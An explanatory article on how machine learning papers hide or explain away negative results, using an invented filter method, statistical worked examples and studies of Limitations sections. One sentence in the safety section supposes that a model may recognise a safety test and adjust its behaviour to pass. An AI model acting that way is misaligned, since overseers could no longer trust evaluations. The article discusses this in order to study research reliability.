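# How machine learning papers explain away their negative results, and what this costs safety research

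## What a negative result is in machine learning, and how it can vanish from a paper

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Many of its papers propose a new method, try it on some problems and report that it scores higher than older methods. A negative result is a finding that the method does not do better than the comparison it was expected to beat. Researchers get such results all the time, but readers seldom see them. In *Position*, an appeal for the publication of negative results, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) describe a field in which thousands of papers a month introduce methods that all seem to surpass the best existing ones. AI safety researchers run the same kind of experiment when they test whether a monitoring tool catches a misbehaving model, so an unreported failure can leave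 people relying on a tool that does not work.

### From an idea to a results table

In an invented example, a small group of researchers wants to improve a chatbot's filter, which flags requests for help with something harmful. They propose having the filter read each request twice, the second time with a short summary of the first reading. They call the method Reread.

The group collects thousands of requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and splits them into three sets. The filter learns from the first set, the training data, by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The researchers have to choose some settings themselves, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is. They try forty combinations of these settings and keep the one that scores best on the second set, the validation data. They don't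 use the third set, the test data, until they have made all their choices.

Keeping the test set locked away during tuning matters because the best of forty combinations will come top partly by happening to suit the examples used to choose it. Its score on those examples is therefore too high. In his course notes, *Proper evaluation protocols*, Fleuret tells students to keep a separate validation set for tuning. He then points out that thousands of researchers have run experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, over hundreds of papers. A field that does this is collectively tuning on the test set, however careful each author is.

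A score on the test data means little alone. The group needs a baseline, an existing or simpler method to compare with, and picks an ordinary filter that reads each request once. It gives the baseline the same forty tries. Chance also enters every run, because the filter starts from random numbers and sees its examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes this randomness, and a new seed gives a new score. Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019), in *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, cite work by Reimers and Gurevych in which the seed alone produced statistically significant differences in the performance of leading methods. So the group trains each filter with five seeds and averages. These are the percentages of correct answers on five sets of test data:

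| Test data | Reread | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts (long) | 91.2 | 90.1 | +1.1 |
| Chat logs (long) | 88.4 | 87.6 | +0.8 |
| Translated requests | 82.1 | 82.4 | −0.3 |
| Code requests | 79.3 | 81.0 | −1.7 |
| Short questions | 84.0 | 85.9 | −1.9 |
| Average | 85.0 | 85.4 | −0.4 |

The baseline leads by 0.4 points on average. A gap that small could be seed noise, so the table does not show that reading twice does harm. But it also gives no reason to think that reading twice helps, as it was meant to.

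If Reread had won, the group would have needed to run one more experiment, because Reread also trains for longer than the ordinary filter and the extra training alone might have produced the improvement. Researchers settle this kind of doubt with an ablation, in which they remove one component (here, the second reading), leave everything else unchanged and measure again. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complain in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that authors too often propose many changes at once without ablations, when sometimes a single change accounts for the gain.

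### What counts as negative

Karl and colleagues define a negative result statistically. They write that the usual null hypothesis of an empirical machine learning paper is that the proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods "on a relevant subset of problems". A result is negative when the experiment cannot reject that hypothesis, so Reread's result counts as negative even if it only matches the baseline. The definition covers only predictive performance and leaves open who decides which problems are relevant. In practice the researchers decide, often after seeing some results.

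The same paper separates failures of new methods from failures of existing ones. Reread is a failure of the first kind, a new method that did not beat the existing ones. An existing method fails when it turns out to perform worse than people believed, for example in a replication, or when somebody finds conditions under which it breaks down. Karl and colleagues' example is a 1994 paper by Bengio and co-authors on vanishing gradients, a difficulty in training networks that process sequences. That failure led others to design the long short-term memory network, which avoids it. Karl and colleagues judge that papers on failures of existing methods are better regarded and published more often. This makes sense because a failed replication corrects something that readers already use, whereas nobody was using Reread.

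### Why a failed attempt is hard to interpret

The researchers who tested Reread do not know why it failed. Perhaps a second reading adds nothing, or a bug cuts off the summary before the second reading begins, or a filter that reads twice needs a much smaller learning rate than any of the forty combinations included. The test could also be at fault, if most of the requests in it are too short for anyone to miss something the first time. Karl and colleagues consider this uncertainty as an objection to publishing failures, and answer that successes have the same weakness, because a small improvement may equally come from a lucky setting or a convenient choice of data. That is fair, but researchers who go looking for a bug when their method loses are more likely to start writing when it wins.

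One case shows how much work it takes to tell the explanations apart. In *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, Aliyev and Rustamov (2026) built a detector for deepfake videos of faces. They took a standard image network and added components that analyse the spatial frequencies in each picture, where faking can leave traces. They decided before the comparison that they would go on to the ablations only if the full design beat a matched baseline. On heavily compressed video it fell 3.66 points short, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. They then audited their own experiment and found eight defects, four of them biased against the frequency idea. When they retrained their components with the baseline's training recipe, the score rose by 3.96 points, which erased the deficit. They also reversed five of the recipe changes one at a time, and only the learning rate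 of the pretrained part had an effect they could distinguish from zero.

With the training recipes matched, Aliyev and Rustamov could detect no difference between the two designs, so the loss had come from the recipe. The tie also has more than one possible explanation. The frequency components used a recipe derived from the baseline's and were never tuned separately. A classifier that used only the frequency information still scored about 85, so that information was useful, but the experiment doesn't show whether the main network already had it or the combined design failed to use it.

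This is roughly the standard that *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) sets for a valuable negative result: a clearly stated hypothesis, controlled conditions, and evidence of where the failure occurs and which assumptions are responsible. The paper notes that such a result often needs stronger controls than a small improvement does. For Reread, those controls mean weeks of extra work on a method its developers no longer believe in.

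### Five ways the failure disappears

They could also publish nothing. When studies go unpublished because their results are negative, the literature suffers from publication bias, also called the file drawer problem. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) calls leaving failures unpublished a rational adaptation to a time when finding someone else's failure took more effort than repeating it. But if next year another group has the idea of reading twice, they will spend months on it without knowing that it has already been tried.

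Or they could leave the code requests and the short questions out of the table. Reread would then average 87.2 and the baseline 86.7, turning a deficit of 0.4 points into a lead of 0.5. Every remaining figure would be correct. This is outcome reporting bias, in which a study is published without its unfavourable results. Gencoglu and colleagues attribute it both to authors who fear that a bad result will devalue a good one and to journals that select for good results, and they doubt that anyone can easily separate the two influences.

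The loss might also never appear. Suppose the group had tried forty combinations of settings for Reread but run the baseline only once, with the settings that came with its code. The baseline might then have scored 83.9, and Reread would have won by 1.1 points with all five datasets reported. This difference in effort is called a tuning asymmetry. It is harder to notice than a missing dataset because the researchers themselves may never learn that they had a negative result. Gencoglu and colleagues list poorly implemented baselines as a typical source of unfair claims to have beaten the state of the art, along with extra training data that only the new method receives.

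Authors can also keep the whole table and change the hypothesis. Reread won on the two datasets with long texts, so its authors can retitle the paper "Rereading helps with long requests" and write an introduction explaining why long texts need a second look. The losses then seem to support the hypothesis, since nobody would expect rereading to help with short questions. Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, named this practice for "hypothesizing after the results are known" and defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if it had come before them. *When Does HARKing Hurt?* also counts failing to report an original hypothesis that the results did not support, which Reread's authors would be doing as well.

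In machine learning the practice can involve little writing. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) gives the example of a researcher who tests various ideas on a benchmark and submits only the most promising. It makes the same point about choosing metrics and datasets. Gencoglu and colleagues describe "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the standard training algorithm. Students modify an earlier model by trial and error until the score is high enough to publish, and somebody supplies an explanation only afterwards. The observation that Reread did well on long texts is a good lead, and the group could test it on new long requests. The problem arises when researchers use the data that suggested a hypothesis as evidence for it.

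Finally, the authors may report the loss and explain it away. "Reread trails on code requests," they write, "probably because our network saw little code in its early training." This post hoc rationale may well be true, and it predicts that the gap should close if they start from a network that has seen plenty of code. If nobody tests that prediction, the rationale lets readers treat evidence against the idea as a sign that the idea has not yet had a fair chance. Nearly any loss could be explained away like this.

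Lipton and Steinhardt object in general to speculation presented as explanation, and their main example is an explanation of a success. The paper that introduced batch normalization, a widely used training technique, attributed its benefits to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", but did not define the term precisely enough to test the claim. Later authors repeated the explanation as well-known fact, although other work suggested that it was mistaken. Steinhardt admits that he did something similar when he blamed a system's vulnerability to attack on the high dimensionality of its data without running an experiment to measure the effect. Calls for better reporting can even add to these untested explanations. Karl and colleagues want researchers whose method failed to analyse why or, where they cannot, to offer an intuition along with research questions, but an intuition that nobody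 checks can become a published excuse.

None of this requires anyone to lie. A researcher who knows her baseline's settings are bad and keeps quiet is deceiving the reader, but if she copied them from the published code in good faith and never thought about them again, it is an oversight. The table is identical in both cases. The difference is what the authors knew and whether they told the reader. The same distinction applies to hypotheses formed after the results are known. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) borrows Hollenbeck and Wright's term THARKing, in which the T stands for "transparently", for cases where authors say openly that the results came first.

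Readers can rarely tell which of the five cases applies, though some are easier to detect than others. Anyone can spot an explanation with no experiment behind it. Readers can detect a neglected baseline only if the authors report how many settings they tried for each method. Dropped datasets, abandoned hypotheses and unpublished studies leave readers nothing to find, and they can badly bias a literature even if every author is honest.

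### Safety research, probes and sparse autoencoders

Casper and Mindermann (2026), writing on behalf of more than 100 contributors in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe technical AI safety research as aiming to make AI systems more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful. It covers assessing how likely and how severe a harm is, building systems that behave as intended, monitoring them in use, and preparing society for the failures that happen anyway. Interpretability research tries to establish what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, which its outputs alone may not reveal. For example, a model that passes a safety test may have recognised the test and adjusted its behaviour, and researchers hope that examining its internals would expose this. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey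 of the field, caution that many studies assume such understanding makes systems safer, and that this assumption remains largely untested.

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers to detect a chosen property, such as whether the model is answering truthfully. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, though the model may not use it. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, without choosing a property in advance. This network rewrites the activations *h* as a much longer list *z* in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds *h* from *z*. In the standard version, training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the sizes of the entries in *z*, so that only a few entries are active at once.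 Researchers call the entries in *z* features, and they try to name what each one stands for, such as a place or a tone of voice, by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features may be illusory or play no causal role in the model's behaviour.

Everything that could happen to Reread can happen to these tools. A probe needs its own baseline, because a flexible enough classifier can score well by memorising. One remedy in the survey is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real labels. SAEs involve more choices, including the length of *z*, the value of λ and the layer to read from, and each gives researchers a chance to tune the new tool more than the old one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on SAE features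 with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. They tried ten hyperparameter settings for each type of probe, chose among them by validation score and only then measured performance on held-out test data. They point out that if they had built probes from a large set of SAEs and picked the winner by its test score, they could have wrongly concluded that SAEs beat the baselines.

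## Why selection and untested excuses mislead

The best score in a search over settings usually overstates how well the chosen setting performs, so Reread's developers saved their test data for last. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse, and Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, warn that it also invalidates the usual measures of uncertainty about the winner's performance. A short calculation gives the size of the bias, and a similar one shows how much an untested excuse can weaken the evidence from a failed experiment.

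### The best of twenty tries

Suppose Reread and the ordinary filter both have a true accuracy of 80%. Scores from single runs of either one follow a bell curve centered on 80 with a standard deviation of 1 point, so about two runs in three land between 79 and 81. The researchers run Reread *k* times and keep the highest score.

The highest of *k* scores is at or below some value *v* only if all *k* of them are. When the runs are independent, the probabilities multiply:

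P(best ≤ *v*) = P(one score ≤ *v*)^*k*

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, start from this step to work out what a search over hyperparameters should be expected to find. A single run has an 84% chance of scoring 81 or less. The chance that twenty runs all do so is 0.84 to the twentieth power, about 3%, so the best of twenty will almost always be above 81 although the method's accuracy is 80. Averaging over every value the best score could take gives its expected value:

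E(best of *k*) = 80 + *k* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)^(*k*−1) φ(*x*) d*x*

Here *x* is a score's distance from 80 in standard deviations, φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at that distance, and Φ(*x*) is the probability of a lower score. The factor *k* is there because any of the *k* runs can have the highest score, and the other *k* − 1 must all score below it. This is the highest-score case of a general formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). A computer has to evaluate the integral numerically.

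| Runs of Reread | Expected best score | Chance of beating one run of an equally good baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 80.6 | 67% |
| 5 | 81.2 | 83% |
| 10 | 81.5 | 91% |
| 20 | 81.9 | 95% |
| 40 | 82.2 | 98% |

The last column can be calculated by counting. If the methods are equally good, each of the 21 runs is equally likely to score highest. Reread has 20 of those runs and the baseline has one, so Reread wins 20 times out of 21. If the baseline gets five runs, Reread wins 20 times out of 25. The expected best score rises quickly over the first few runs and then more slowly, so five runs give the baseline 1.2 of the 1.9 points that Reread gained from twenty.

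The bell curve is an assumption, but it matters little when there are few runs. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) cites a 1954 bound for independent scores drawn from the same distribution, whatever its shape. With this mean and standard deviation, the expected best score is at most 81.3 for five runs and about 83.0 for twenty.

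Whether the candidates' scores are independent matters more. Researchers normally score all candidates on the same test examples, and an easy batch raises every score without favouring any candidate. Viakhirev and colleagues measured the effect with eight configurations of one language model and a budget of 64 exam questions. The winner's score was 3.1 points too high on average when all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, and 18.9 points too high when each answered a separate set of eight, partly because a score from only eight questions is imprecise.

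### Luck and settings that matter

So far the spread between runs has been pure luck. Now suppose that the twenty runs use twenty different learning rates, and that some learning rates really are better. If the true accuracies again average 80 with a standard deviation of 1, the expected best scores are the same as before. The difference appears when the researchers test the winner on fresh held-out data:

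| | Reread, best of 20 | Baseline, one try | Baseline, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score used to pick the winner | 81.9 | 80.0 | 81.9 |
| Fresh test, if the spread is luck | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Fresh test, if the settings matter | 81.9 | 80.0 | 81.9 |

If the spread is luck, a fresh test removes the false gain. If the settings matter, the gain survives, because the tuned filter really is 81.9% accurate. But it would be wrong to credit the second reading for that gain, since the ordinary filter would have done equally well with twenty tries. Only equal tuning effort removes this advantage, however much held-out data there is.

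Settings can matter far more than in this example. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave 31 people the same image classifier, data and random seed, and up to two hours to tune the settings. The researchers then trained the classifier ten times with each person's final settings and measured its accuracy on separate test images. More experienced people generally got higher accuracy, but even among the experts the results could differ by 5 points, which is more than the improvement many papers claim.

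Most real searches mix luck with real differences. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, borrow a formula from animal breeding to separate them. If the candidates' true quality has variance *s*² and the measurement error has variance *e*², the share of the winner's advantage that survives on fresh data is on average

*h*² = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

If a quarter of the variance between the twenty runs comes from real differences, about 0.5 of the 1.9 points is real and the other 1.4 will disappear.

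Hu and Tang tested the formula on language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. A program kept each rewrite that scored better on a small selection set. With 16 questions in that set, the best of four rewrites kept 1% to 51% of its measured advantage over the group's average on held-out questions. By the end of the preregistered runs, selection scores were 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They found the same problem in GEPA, an existing tool for improving prompts. Starting from its own best program and using 16 validation questions, GEPA raised its validation scores by 25 points on each of two tasks, while held-out accuracy rose by 1.6 and 4.1 points.

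When Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions, the selection bias disappeared on average, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points, as much as a typical gain. Detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

The luck of a random seed can make a real difference to a network's performance. Viakhirev and colleagues trained one small classifier with sixteen seeds, and the resulting networks differed by up to 2.4 points even on the full pool of examples. A lucky seed can therefore produce a network that also scores better on fresh test data. Other researchers who train the same method with a new seed should not expect the same luck, so a claim about the method also needs fresh training runs.

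Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found both kinds of advantage in their own result. They wrote Orcetra, a simple program that searches for a good model for a table of data, and compared it with two established programs, FLAML and AutoGluon. With a nominal limit of 60 seconds, Orcetra won on 57.1% of 513 datasets. But it had picked its models by their test scores, and it had run well past the time limit, taking a median of 120 seconds against 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults and repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets. Orcetra's share of wins on these fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and they could no longer distinguish it statistically from either competitor.

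To see how much selecting on test data had contributed, they scored the same searches under both selection rules. Selecting on validation data instead lowered Orcetra's result by 4.8 percentage points. They attribute most of the remaining loss to unequal computing time, which is plausible, but they reached that conclusion by elimination. An earlier comparison fits this explanation poorly. With a 30-second limit, Orcetra and FLAML used almost the same median time, and Orcetra still won on 78.4% of the datasets.

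Their original advantage over FLAML came from a bias that pushed in the same direction on dataset after dataset, but it had also looked extremely secure. A statistical test gave a p-value of about 10^−45, meaning that two equal programs would almost never produce such a lopsided record by chance. Adding more datasets only makes such a bias look more significant.

Equal effort is hard to define because the winner can depend on how many tries each method gets. On a sentiment classification task, Dodge and colleagues found that logistic regression, a simple method, had a higher expected score than a neural network when each got fewer than ten tries, but the neural network overtook it with larger budgets. A comparison with five tries each and one with fifty tries each would both be equal, yet they would have different winners. Dodge and colleagues therefore recommend reporting expected performance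 at every budget, although their estimator is biased, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. The results of Anand and colleagues also suggest that an inventor's twenty tries on her own method are probably worth more than her twenty tries on a baseline she barely knows.

### What an excuse does to a failed test

Suppose now that the comparison was fair and Reread lost. Before the experiment, the researchers thought it equally likely that the method works or doesn't. A method that works would fail an experiment like theirs with probability 0.2, and a method that doesn't would fail with probability 0.8. Bayes' rule gives the belief they should hold afterwards:

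P(works | failure) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.20

Then somebody suggests that a bug cut off the summaries before the second reading. With that bug, Reread would fail with probability 0.8 however good the idea is. If the researchers would have put the chance of such a bug at 0.25 before seeing any results, a working method would fail with probability 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. A useless method would still fail with probability 0.8. Belief in the method should therefore fall to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.8), or about 0.30.

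If researchers treat the bug as certain, failure is equally likely whether or not the method works, so the experiment leaves their belief that it works at 0.50.

| How the researchers treat the excuse | Belief that Reread works |
|---|---|
| They consider no excuse | 0.20 |
| They give one excuse a probability of 0.25 | 0.30 |
| They consider four independent excuses of this kind, each at 0.25 | 0.43 |
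| They take one excuse as certain | 0.50 |

An untested excuse therefore deserves some weight, and 0.30 is the right answer for someone who can't check it. The failure also raises the probability of the bug from 0.25 to 0.35. It is a mistake to then treat the bug as certain, but this is easy to do when a paper offers the explanation in its discussion section and nobody mentions the doubt again. Several modest excuses can have nearly the same effect, as the third row shows.

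The researchers can recover the lost information by printing the summaries and checking whether they are cut off. The outcome of this check doesn't depend on whether rereading is a good idea. If the summaries are complete, the excuse fails and belief drops to 0.20, where it would have been without the excuse. If they are cut off, belief returns to 0.50, and the researchers can fix the bug and run the experiment again. A second failure would then lower belief to 0.20, and a success would raise it to 0.80. Even a check that gives the right answer nine times in ten would lower belief to 0.22 if it found no bug.

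The harm grows as failures accumulate. Suppose Reread fails three separate tests and its authors find a new excuse each time. If each excuse has a probability of 0.25, belief in Reread should fall to 0.08. If they accept every excuse as certain, belief will stay at 0.50 as long as they keep finding new excuses.

Philosophers of science call this difficulty the Duhem–Quine problem. An experiment always tests a theory together with assumptions about the equipment, the data and so on, so a failure does not show which of them is wrong. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, used probabilities to divide the blame among the hypotheses. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, concludes from this approach that people who hold on to a theory after a failure may be reasoning correctly from a strong prior belief. If Reread's inventor had started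 at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the failure and the possible bug would leave her at 0.80. A colleague who started at 0.5 would be at 0.30 on the same evidence, and neither would have made an error.

Philosophers disagree about whether Bayes' rule solves the problem. Strevens argues in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against those who think no solution exists, and he offers a different Bayesian one. The rule is also hard to apply to machine learning papers because authors hardly ever state their probabilities. A reader can calculate how much an excuse is worth at 0.25, but still won't know from the calculation whether 0.25 is right for the excuse in a particular paper.

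### When the excuse is right

Some excuses are correct, and a rule against them would make teams abandon methods that work. If the chance of a bug is 0.25, a team that dropped every method after one failure would discard 35% of the working ones. Aliyev and Rustamov's deepfake detector would have looked worse than its baseline if they had not suspected the training recipe and checked it.

Gershman describes the best-known case from astronomy, the discovery of Neptune. Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams independently calculated that the gravity of an unseen planet could explain the irregularities. They devised this explanation after the fact to save Newton's theory, and it proved correct when observers found Neptune a year later.

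Le Verrier then used the same method on Mercury, whose orbit also departed from prediction, and proposed another planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity later accounted for Mercury's orbit without it. Both proposals came from a leading astronomer defending a very successful theory, so a contemporary would have had good reason to find Vulcan as plausible as Neptune. The reported sightings also show that a loose test can seem to confirm a false excuse.

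Reasoning backwards from a result is a good way to find hypotheses. For example, Reread may have failed on code because its network was trained on little code, and this guess suggests an experiment that nobody had a reason to run before.

### From one paper to a whole field

Selection and excuses also affect how many of a field's published claims are true. Ioannidis, in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, a medical essay from 2005, modelled this with four quantities. *R* is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that a field tests. Power, written 1 − β, is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists, and α is the chance that it finds one that doesn't, usually 0.05. The fourth quantity, *u*, stands for bias. It is the share of analyses that should not have produced a finding but that researchers report as findings anyway. The proportion of claimed findings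 that are true is then

[(1 − β)*R* + *u*β*R*] / [*R* + α − β*R* + *u* − *u*α + *u*β*R*]

To illustrate the formula, suppose researchers test 1,100 ideas, of which 100 work, so the ratio *R* is 1 to 10. Their studies have a power of 0.8.

| | Claims about the 100 ideas that work | Claims about the 1,000 that don't | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| Bias *u* = 0.3 | 86 | 335 | 20% |

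With no bias, researchers detect 80 of the good ideas, and 5% of the bad ones pass by chance. When *u* is 0.3, they also turn three in ten of the remaining failures into successes. This adds 6 true claims and 285 false ones, because nearly all the failures come from ideas that don't work. About one in five of the reported successes is then true, which matches Ioannidis's estimate for a well-powered exploratory study in epidemiology at these odds. If the researchers also leave the other 679 results unpublished, readers will see 421 successes and no failures.

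Honest teams can together produce a similar result. Suppose ten teams test each idea without bias, and the field accepts an idea as soon as one team reports success. At the same odds and power, only about 20% of the accepted ideas would be true, because each false idea has ten chances to pass.

In the same essay, Ioannidis gave artificial intelligence as an example of a field where methods are still experimental and researchers report only the best results. By the earlier arithmetic, if researchers try their own method twenty times and the baseline five, and claim an improvement whenever their best score is higher, they would claim one for 800 of 1,000 ideas that add nothing. Even if they also claimed one for all 100 good ideas, only one claim in nine would be true.

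That figure is an illustration, and so is the 20%. Ioannidis writes that it can be proven that most claimed findings are false, but the proof depends on the values he assumes. Under the same model, about 85% of claimed findings are true if they come from well-run randomised trials of treatments with an even chance of working. He concedes that any estimate of the prior odds would be "considerably subjective". He also assumes that bias is equally common for true and false hypotheses. If researchers are better at rescuing good ideas than bad ones, because they have sound reasons to persist, he overstates the problem. And he treats every hypothesis as either true or false, whereas Reread might help by one point on long requests and do nothing elsewhere.

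Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, applies similar reasoning to AI systems that search the literature, propose hypotheses and review the results. Chauhan multiplies one factor each for the bias added by retrieval, writing and automated review (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2), and concludes that these systems make the distortion in the literature about 2.18 times as large. The factors are rough translations of findings from related research, and nobody measured them in a working system. Chauhan also defines each factor as at least 1, so the product could never have shown a system reducing the bias. Estimating how common weak baselines and untested excuses are requires counting them in actual papers.

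## What authors write about their own failures

ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on natural language processing (the part of machine learning that deals with text), require every accepted paper to include a Limitations section, where authors describe the weaknesses of their work. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) collected these sections from 16,067 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and counted the weaknesses that authors admitted.

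The researchers had too many sections to read by hand, so they used language models for most of the labelling. One model split each section into statements, and a second assigned each statement a category from a list. The list began with 18 kinds of limitation and 7 kinds of other statement, such as plans for future work. The second model could propose new categories, and the researchers decided which to accept. The final list had 40 kinds of limitation and 10 kinds of other statement.

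To check the labels, the researchers coded 150 sections themselves. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.644 among the human coders and 0.647 with the model included as another coder. The model therefore disagreed with people about as much as they disagreed with each other, which was a fair amount. The human coders agreed well on what counts as future work (0.82) but much less on what counts as a statement of strong results (0.51). These figures cover only the 25 original categories. The category for methods that perform badly was added later, so its reliability is unknown, although the researchers judged 91.5% of the model's new labels in the sample correct.

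### What changed when the section became compulsory

Fewer than one paper in ten had a Limitations section before the rule requiring one took effect at EMNLP 2022. At that conference, 97.8% of papers had one, and by EMNLP 2025 every paper did. Of the 15,944 papers accepted under the rule, the researchers found only 45 that didn't discuss limitations under that name anywhere.

Since 2023, the median length of a limitations section has been between 138 and 150 words. The average number of different limitations in a section rose from 1.6 at ACL 2020 to 3.0 at EMNLP 2025, so authors now give each one about fifty words. The most common kind is a scope limitation, in which authors state what they left out, such as other languages or larger models. Scope limitations appeared in about 30% of the sections in 2020 and in more than 65% in 2025. Over the same years, fewer authors reported weaknesses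 in the design of the method itself, and scope limitations overtook these almost exactly when the rule came in.

Scope limitations may have become more common because authors who must admit something choose an admission that does not undermine the results they report, such as "We tested only English". But Thaeprasit and colleagues warn that large language models spread through the field at the same time, and many researchers cannot afford to test the largest ones. The data give this explanation some support. The fastest-growing scope limitation concerned the size of the models tested, and papers with no authors from large companies reported scope limitations more often than papers written entirely at such companies (63.6% against 56.6%). The early figures also come from a small, self-selected group, since only 77 papers from 2020 had a limitations section and their authors had volunteered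 it. Part of the change may therefore come from comparing authors who wanted to discuss their weaknesses with authors who had to.

### How many admit that a method lost

The category "empirical underperformance" covers methods that fail to match a baseline, a leading model, human experts or a theoretical maximum, and methods that bring only a marginal improvement. It would include a statement by Reread's developers that their filter trails on code requests. Thaeprasit and colleagues found admissions of underperformance in 1,142 papers, or 7.1%, and scope limitations in almost nine times as many.

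This 7.1% includes some papers with no negative result, since a method can beat every baseline and still fall short of human experts. It also misses papers that report a loss in a results table but don't mention it in the Limitations section, so it is not the rate of negative results.

At ACL, authors admitted underperformance in 12.2% of the 337 short papers, against 7.5% of the long papers and 7.5% of those in Findings, a companion series. Short papers might be expected to have a higher rate, because authors often use that format for small experiments and negative results, but the difference could easily be chance. Its p-value was 0.007 taken alone and 0.266 after the researchers corrected for having compared the formats on 39 kinds of limitation. With that many comparisons, a few will look striking by luck. The difference between papers written entirely at large companies (9.0%) and papers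 with no large-company authors (6.9%) could also easily be chance.

Authors seldom report flaws that would cast doubt on their positive results. About 6% of papers mention a flaw in their evaluation, a broad category that includes missing ablations and the lack of a comparable baseline. Fewer than 3% report that their method depends heavily on its hyperparameters or random seed. There is no separate category for unequal tuning of a method and its baselines.

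### What authors put next to an admission

Suppose this is the section on Reread: "Reread improves accuracy on long requests. It trails on code requests. We leave code to future work." Thaeprasit and colleagues call the positive result before the limitation a "preemptive buffer" and the promise of future work after it a "soft landing". They also use "soft landing" for a justification that follows the limitation.

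To find out whether these sequences occur more often than chance would produce, they used a permutation test. Plans for future work are common everywhere in these sections, so many will follow a limitation whatever the authors intend. The researchers therefore shuffled the order of the statements within each paper 2,000 times and counted the sequences again. Shuffling keeps the same statements in each paper and destroys only their order. The table shows how often each kind of statement appeared among all the non-limitation statements in the same position:

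| Kind of statement | Position | Actual order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future work | Just after a limitation | 40.2% | 32.8% |
| Justification | Just after a limitation | 19.7% | 17.0% |
| Steps taken against the problem | Just after a limitation | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| Strong results | Just after a limitation | 4.5% | 11.8% |
| Strong results | Just before a limitation | 17.5% | 11.8% |

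All five differences are statistically significant. Papers most often report strong results directly before admitting a limitation when that limitation is underperformance. Of the 1,001 admissions of underperformance that directly followed another statement, 233 (23.3%) followed a report of strong results, compared with 9.1% after shuffling.

None of this proves that the authors meant to soften anything, as Thaeprasit and colleagues say. Writers commonly start with what they achieved and end with what they will do next, and shuffling a section removes that order. This convention would also explain why strong results so rarely follow a limitation. It explains less well why the buffer appears before underperformance at 2.6 times the shuffled rate, when the figure for the next four limitations on the list is only 1.7 to 1.9 times. But an author who writes that a method does better on long requests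 and worse on code could be trying to distract from the worse result or just giving an accurate comparison, and the order would be the same in both cases.

Authors follow a limitation with a justification more than twice as often as with an account of what they did about it, and this is the more important finding for untested excuses. A justification can be sound, for example when the authors could not afford a larger model. But readers could use the steps authors took to judge how serious the problem is, and authors can report those steps even when they did not work. They do this more often for some problems than for others. When they admit that test data may have leaked into the training data, they describe such steps immediately afterwards 24% of the time.

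A few sections, 90 of them in 2025, contain no admission. In the ones the researchers read, the limitation appeared only as a plan for future work. Reread's developers could write that code requests "remain an area for future exploration" without mentioning that they had already tested Reread on code requests and found that it did worse.

### Papers whose main message is negative

An admission in the last section of a paper is easy to miss because many people read only the abstract. In *Did AI get more negative recently?*, Beese, Altunbaş and colleagues (2022) labelled 1,550 titles and abstracts by hand on a scale from −1 to +1 and trained a classifier to score more than 41,000 papers from 1984 to 2021. The classifier rated 3.9% of papers in natural language processing and 2.3% in the rest of machine learning as negative.

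They call a paper negative if it criticises earlier work. Their example is an abstract showing that the language model BERT had done well on a test of argument comprehension only by exploiting accidental cues in the data. Karl and colleagues would call this the failure of an existing method. The scale does not cover authors whose own new method failed, so the 4% is weak evidence of how many of them publish.

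The figure may also be somewhat low, because when the classifier was badly wrong, it had often scored a very negative paper as very positive. These errors came from phrases such as "we propose" or from the announcement of a new dataset at the end. The share also rose, at least in natural language processing, from 2% in 2015 to 4% in the last years of the data.

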